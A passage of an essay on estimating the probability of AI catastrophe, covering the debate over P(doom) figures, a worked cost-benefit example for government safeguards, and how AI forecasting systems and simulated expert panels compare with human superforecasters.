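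Those totals are large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, most of them about events that aren't rare. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough. If all the questions were about events with a chance below 1%, roughly 1,000 would be enough, because the faithful forecaster would expect about five of the events to happen and the other would expect ten. A sponsor with enough money could run a tournament like that on bank failures, dam collapses and freak weather. It would identify people who are good at estimating small probabilities in general, but officials would still have to decide whether that skill carries over to AI.

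Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI could change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about catastrophe are more likely to take up forecasting. They add that the logarithmic rule penalizes forecasters harshly for dismissing a real danger, which gives an unsure forecaster a reason to lean toward a high estimate. That is a fair point, but prizes for coming first push forecasters the other way, toward zero. They mention that forecasters may also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but leave those reasons aside because the people who want restrictions cite high estimates.

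### Replies to the case

A government that declines to give a probability still acts on one implicitly. If a ministry considers a safeguard and rejects it, it has treated the risk as too small to justify the safeguard, even if nobody wrote down a figure. Narayanan and Kapoor also make such judgments. They say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and "likely to increase" existential risk, which is a claim about the probability of the same unprecedented event. A reader raised this point in a comment under their essay, asking whether uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument.

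The best argument for doing nothing without a risk estimate is that governments should leave people alone unless they can justify interfering. But that is a political principle, and it doesn't follow from anything about forecasting. Someone who thinks a government's first duty is to keep its citizens alive would put the burden of proof on the companies building AI systems.

Replacing numbers with words doesn't solve the problem either. Friedman, Baker and colleagues found in *The Value of Precision* (2017) that geopolitical forecasts consistently lost accuracy when rounded to the broad categories recommended to intelligence analysts. The forecasts were mostly short-range, so this is weaker evidence about forecasts for 2100. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, to show that people interpret the same number very differently. She called herself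 a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. But their example also helps to show why numbers are useful. If she had said only that she was an optimist, nobody would have known she thought the chance of doom was that high.

The spread of the estimates can be useful too. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor take such a range as a sign that the numbers are guesses. It is at least a good reason to distrust any official who presents one of them as the expert view, and it can help researchers work out where the disagreement comes from. The right figure could still lie outside the range, since everyone might share the same mistake.

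The two sides are closest on forecasts that can be checked. Narayanan and Kapoor accept governments using forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, provided that the tests reflect real work. Conditional forecasts can also help. Tetlock and colleagues, replying to the political scientist Paul Poast, agree that a policymaker would learn more from how sanctions would change the odds of Iran getting a nuclear bomb than from the odds alone. But when a government chooses between two policies, only the forecast for the one it adopts can be checked against what happens.

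Harford is sceptical of P(doom) but sees some promise in forecasting smaller losses, such as a billion pounds or a thousand lives, because people will observe those and they "might well tell us something about larger risks". Asteroid researchers similarly use small impacts to estimate the risk of large ones. This method would work for AI if large disasters were simply bigger versions of small ones. Data on AI-assisted thefts might help forecasters estimate the risk of a larger theft but be almost no help in estimating the risk that a system will escape human control.

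Harford also argues that a correct number may not help. He retells a story about planners at a mainframe computer company who forecast the world's demand for computing power. Their forecast might have been accurate, but they hadn't asked whether the computing would happen on mainframes or on laptops and game consoles. Similarly, an official who knew for certain that the risk from AI was 3% would still not know which laboratory, weapon or power grid to worry about.

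### A safeguard with a price

Whether the disagreement over probabilities matters depends on what a government is considering buying. Suppose a country of 50 million people values each life at $2 million, so losing everyone would be a $100 trillion loss. It can buy a safeguard that would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. If the risk is 1%, the safeguard is worth 0.1% of $100 trillion, or $100 billion. These figures are invented, but the method works with any others. The table compares three prices with the safeguard's value if the risk is about 0.4% (the superforecasters' estimate), 3% (the AI experts' estimate) or 10%. Harford quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, as putting the risk above 10% within the next decade alone.

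| Price of the safeguard | Risk at which it breaks even | If the risk is 0.4% | If the risk is 3% | If the risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.1% | Buy | Buy | Buy |
| $100 billion | 1% | Don't buy | Buy | Buy |
| $2 trillion | 20% | Don't buy | Don't buy | Don't buy |

At a cost of $10 billion, the superforecasters and Hubinger should both vote in favour, and the ministry can skip the argument about P(doom). This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that governments should choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates. At $2 trillion, everyone should vote against. Between $40 billion and $1 trillion, the estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point, and the ministry has to take a view on the risk, because refusing to use a number amounts to siding with the superforecasters.

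The break-even risk also depends on how much of the danger a safeguard removes. If a $100 billion safeguard removes a hundredth of the danger instead of a tenth, it breaks even at a risk of 10% instead of 1%. Forecasters have no better record of predicting how well safeguards against extinction work than of predicting extinction itself. If a measure makes the danger worse, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI development to do, no level of risk can justify it, and a higher P(doom) is a stronger reason to avoid it. Much of their disagreement with people who want restrictions is therefore about what restrictions would do, which no estimate of the overall risk can settle.

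The value placed on the loss can outweigh every other factor in the calculation. If the country counted all 8 billion people alive instead of its own 50 million, the $2 trillion safeguard would break even at a risk of about 0.13%, and even the superforecasters' estimate would justify it. Counting people not yet born would lower the threshold much further. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal hell is reason enough to believe in God. A government can avoid this problem by limiting whose lives it counts and how much it will spend, but it has to make those choices itself because they are not forecasts.

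Another reader of the essay pointed out that published estimates are hard to use in a calculation like this because they already include the precautions forecasters expect people to take. A superforecaster may say 0.4% partly because they assume that governments will buy safeguards of this kind. If a ministry then uses the 0.4% as a reason not to buy one, it removes part of the basis for the estimate. The ministry would have to ask the forecasters for the risk with and without the safeguard.

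## Can AI models replace the paid forecasters?

A ministry that wanted to compare ten safeguards against an AI catastrophe would need at least eleven forecasts of the risk, one with no new safeguard and one with each of the ten. Human superforecasters would take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars. In July 2026 Alexander tried FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, by asking for the chance that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. He got an answer of 7%, with 212 sources, in five minutes for $8. A system from another firm, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. Similar forecasts can share a mistake, though, and nobody will know whether the rate has halved until 2040.

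These products are language models with extra software that typically splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, and combines several forecasts into one.

### How they compare with the best humans

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, tests models on events that haven't happened yet, so, as Epoch AI points out, no model can have memorized the answers. Templates automatically generate its dataset questions from records such as share prices and economic statistics, while its market questions come from sites such as Metaculus and Polymarket. A new system joins the main ranking 50 days after it submits forecasts, so its first score covers only events less than two months away.

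The benchmark's accuracy index gives 100 to a perfect forecaster and 50 to someone who answers 50% every time. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) lists scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialized AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people, and just over 61 for language models without special tuning. The top two scores correspond to Brier scores of about 0.097, and the score for ordinary people to about 0.138.

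In July the leading system came from the company Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, the humans would lead by at least the observed margin about 41% of the time by chance. The result therefore doesn't show a difference between them, but it doesn't prove they are equal. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had projected that AI would catch up in November 2026, which was about four months too late.

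However, the human score comes from forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024 on different questions. The institute adjusts statistically for difficulty, but admits that the adjustment grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas the firm's clients pay for teams that argue and revise. The objection is sound, though Good Judgment has a commercial interest in making it. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026.

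Metaculus avoids the problem by giving humans and AI systems ("bots") the same questions in the same months. In spring 2026 it compared ten of its professional forecasters with the ten best bots on 99 questions that resolved by May, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter. The bots finished 1.25 points per question behind, compared with 20 a year earlier. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap had narrowed to 0.26 points by the summer round. Two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

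The Metaculus Cup is a looser test, open to anyone, with about fifty questions a season on topics such as elections and wars. Humans took the first two places in spring 2026, and Preseen's bot came third. De Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on August 20, with the summer Cup still running, a bot was in first place and bots held five of the top ten. He works with Preseen but cautions that these contests are more like exhibition matches. Preseen's bot had fallen to 40th place by July, which shows how much luck affects results over fifty questions.

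### Are they forecasting or copying?

ForecastBench shows systems the current market price on market questions. Good Judgment points out that the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with those prices, so it was doing little more than repeating them. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark in August, including the superforecasters' median, had reliably beaten the price after correcting for the number tested.

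The Financial Times found something similar when it tested an AI system on American interest-rate decisions. The system did no worse than the market, but it relied heavily on market data. Good Judgment replies that its superforecasters beat the market on these decisions, and that they gave a September 2025 cut a 100% chance when the market was in the low 90s. The extra confidence improved their Brier score on that one decision by less than 0.01.

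Copying market prices does little harm when the question is next month's interest rate, because many well-informed people bet on it. There is no comparable price for an AI catastrophe by 2050, so a system that forecasts well mainly by copying markets would lose its advantage on that question.

### A weekly risk figure from four models

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a public dashboard of AI models' forecasts of catastrophic risk. It began in September with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. These were the four eligible models that scored highest on an index of general ability, limited to one per model family. Every week, each model runs its own web searches and submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. The headline figure is the unweighted median, which for four models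 is the average of the middle two.

| Event | AI models, September 2026 | LEAP experts, May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

Both sources define a catastrophe as the death of about a tenth of humanity, with slightly different wording. Their estimates differ most for the 2030s and 2040s, when the models' medians imply a risk from AI of about 0.29% a year, compared with 0.09% for the experts. After 2050, the yearly risk falls to 0.14% for the models and 0.06% for the experts. For the next 12 months, the models gave only 0.01%.

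The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The middle two averaged 6% and neither exceeded 7.5%, so both were at least 4.5%. Three of the models were therefore fairly close together, and the fourth, Opus 5, was slightly below the human experts.

With so few models, a change in membership can change the headline figure. If the four forecasts were 1.5%, 5%, 7% and 7.5%, the median would be 6%. If a new model that gives 2% replaced the highest, the median would drop to 3.5%, even if nothing had happened in the world. The dashboard uses the highest-scoring models, so its membership will change as companies release better ones. The institute publishes each model's forecast separately, so readers can check whether the same models have changed their estimates.

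The models also forecast the best score on the ability index six months ahead, then estimate the risk if AI does better than they expect. Assuming a score at the top quarter of each model's own range raised the estimated risk of catastrophe by 2030 to roughly 0.7%, 1.42 times the estimate without that assumption. If the models are good at such conditional forecasts, an official could use them to decide how much a surprisingly strong new model should change the risk estimate.

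### Simulated panels of experts

Language models can also replace the experts in a Delphi study, as they did for eight of SaferAI's nine cyber risk models. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested how well this works. They had one model play five roles, including a malware analyst, a former intelligence officer and a compliance officer, in the usual Delphi rounds, while another copy of the model summarized the arguments.

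Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panel on questions with known answers. They took published scores of AI systems on three hacking benchmarks, hid one score at a time, and had the panel estimate it from the rest in a single round. The panels running on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, while guessing the average of the other scores was off by 12 to 20. When the researchers removed the names of the systems and benchmarks, the panels lost most of their skill, so their estimates depended on information the models had about each system and not just on a pattern in the numbers.

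The researchers then compared simulated panels with real ones. In an earlier study, two groups of human specialists had estimated how likely someone was to succeed in developing malware with AI help. The two groups' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, while those of GPT-5.1's simulated panel differed from the first group's by only 5 points. In a repeat of SaferAI's ransomware study, the simulated panels came close to the human medians on probabilities, but not on the number of attackers or how often they would strike.

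The simulated experts' estimates of ransom payments were also too low. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000. The question was about victims who pay, but most of the simulated experts started from the average over all victims, about $165,000. After the researchers reworded the question, GPT-5.1's panel came within 6% of the human median. The researchers looked into the problem because they had a human answer to compare with. A government would most want a cheap substitute for new questions, where there is no human answer and a mistake like this could easily go unnoticed.

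The third comparison covered how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050 under high warming, the simulated panels' medians were about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human experts' 120. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. Simulated panels therefore seem useful for estimating values in a risk model that are close to quantities people already understand, but much less useful for distant outcomes.

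### What a client can now buy

Lorenz and Fritz estimate that a normal three-round Delphi study takes three to four months and that its experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. Researchers can rerun a study simulated with AI models whenever the evidence changes. For example, adding newer observations to the ice-sheet briefing lowered GPT-5.1's median estimates by 11% to 28%.

FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen all offer conditional forecasts, which prediction markets rarely offer. The $231,000 that Open Philanthropy paid for its superforecaster review would buy nearly 29,000 forecasts at $8 a question. Clients can also keep their questions and documents private. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* advertises a small model that a client can train for its own field and run in its own cloud, so a security agency would not have to send secret reports to a forecasting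 firm.

Buyers can check some of these products quickly. In *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, Roberts (2026) found that a system from the firm Samaya beat analysts' earnings estimates 40 times out of 50. Companies report earnings every quarter, so a bad system would soon lose its customers. A ministry that buys a forecast for 2050 would have to wait decades to check it against the outcome.

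Because AI forecasts are cheap, a client could easily word a question in fifty ways and publish only the answer it likes. The low price also makes forecasts easier to check. If the client publishes the exact question and the system it used, a critic can run the question again for a few dollars, which nobody could do with a human panel.

The established firms are adopting AI. Good Judgment uses it for tasks ranging from drafting questions to writing reports, but keeps humans involved in every client forecast. The company says AI has not matched its superforecasters in client work, though the sample is small.

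### Distant, rare and conditional questions

A good score on ForecastBench is almost no evidence that a system can estimate the chance of catastrophe. Forecasting 6% when the true chance is 2% worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0016, about a twenty-fifth of the gap between superforecasters and ordinary people on the benchmark.

Conditional questions are a known weakness of AI systems. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on these questions about a year ago and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute told Alexander that the systems had probably improved but were still behind top superforecasters. The institute is now using Freeciv, a strategy game, to study whether AI can forecast the effects of a decision. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing,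 and play on many times to measure the effect, which is impossible with a real law.

AI systems may also share human forecasters' tendency to underestimate AI progress. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and that AI solved one in September.

Like AI models, humans have no proven skill at estimating small risks decades ahead. AI models might be easier than humans to test on rare events, because a tournament of 1,000 questions about very unlikely events would cost only about $8,000 at FutureSearch's price.

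### Shared sources and shared makers

Models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes, and those that search the web can find LEAP's 2% or Amodei's 25% before they answer. A model may therefore agree with a human panel partly because it has seen the panel's estimate.

Repeating human forecasts can be useful. *LLMs as professional forecasters* (2025) simulated the Philadelphia Fed's survey of economists, and the simulated forecasts were often more accurate than the real ones. The researchers attribute this to information the models extracted from past human forecasts. But economists have decades of scored forecasts behind them, whereas nobody has scored a forecast of AI catastrophe made decades ahead.

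Giving one model several roles adds little independence. In the ransomware study, estimates from different roles on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points at first and by 0.5 after the roles had seen the summary. Estimates from the same role on different models differed by 4.8 points at first and by 4.4 afterwards. A government that wants a second opinion needs a different model, but the dashboard's four models come from only two companies, which limits their independence.

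Those companies also have an interest in what people believe about AI risk, and they control how their models learn to discuss it. The forecasts so far show no simple bias. The models' median is higher than the human experts', and the lowest estimate came from an Anthropic model, although Anthropic's chief executive is among the industry's most outspoken pessimists. But four forecasts are too few to rule out a subtler influence. Alexander suggests that prediction markets would expose a biased system, because better systems would win money from it. That might work for forecasts about next year's elections, but few traders would lock up money until 2050 to correct a biased forecast.

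Using models from several other makers would reduce any one company's influence. Lorenz and Fritz found that two models with downloadable weights, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, did about as well as the leading commercial ones on the hacking benchmarks. A government could run such models on its own computers, although their makers sell AI too.

### Who answers for the number?

Alexander asked two AI systems for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, a cause his own movement was spending heavily on. FutureSearch put it at 1% and Preseen at 2.2%. Although he is enthusiastic about these systems, he decided that they were probably not good at this kind of question and remained hopeful about a treaty. He may be right, but a minister could use the same reasoning to dismiss any unwelcome forecast.

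Harford worries that officials who get a number at the push of a button will miss the thinking that produces it. A good scenario exercise is valuable partly because experts and decision makers have to work through the possibilities together. De Neufville thinks AI's speed helps here, because officials need to know why something is likely and what would change the odds, and they can ask an AI system repeated follow-up questions without reconvening a panel.

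Officials remain responsible for their decisions even if an AI model forecasts quickly and answers follow-up questions. If a safeguard fails, a legislature can call the minister to explain the decision and the head of a forecasting firm to explain the forecast, but an AI company may have withdrawn its model by then. A ministry that relies on a model would need to save the exact question, the model's version, its sources and its written reasons on the day the ministry decides.
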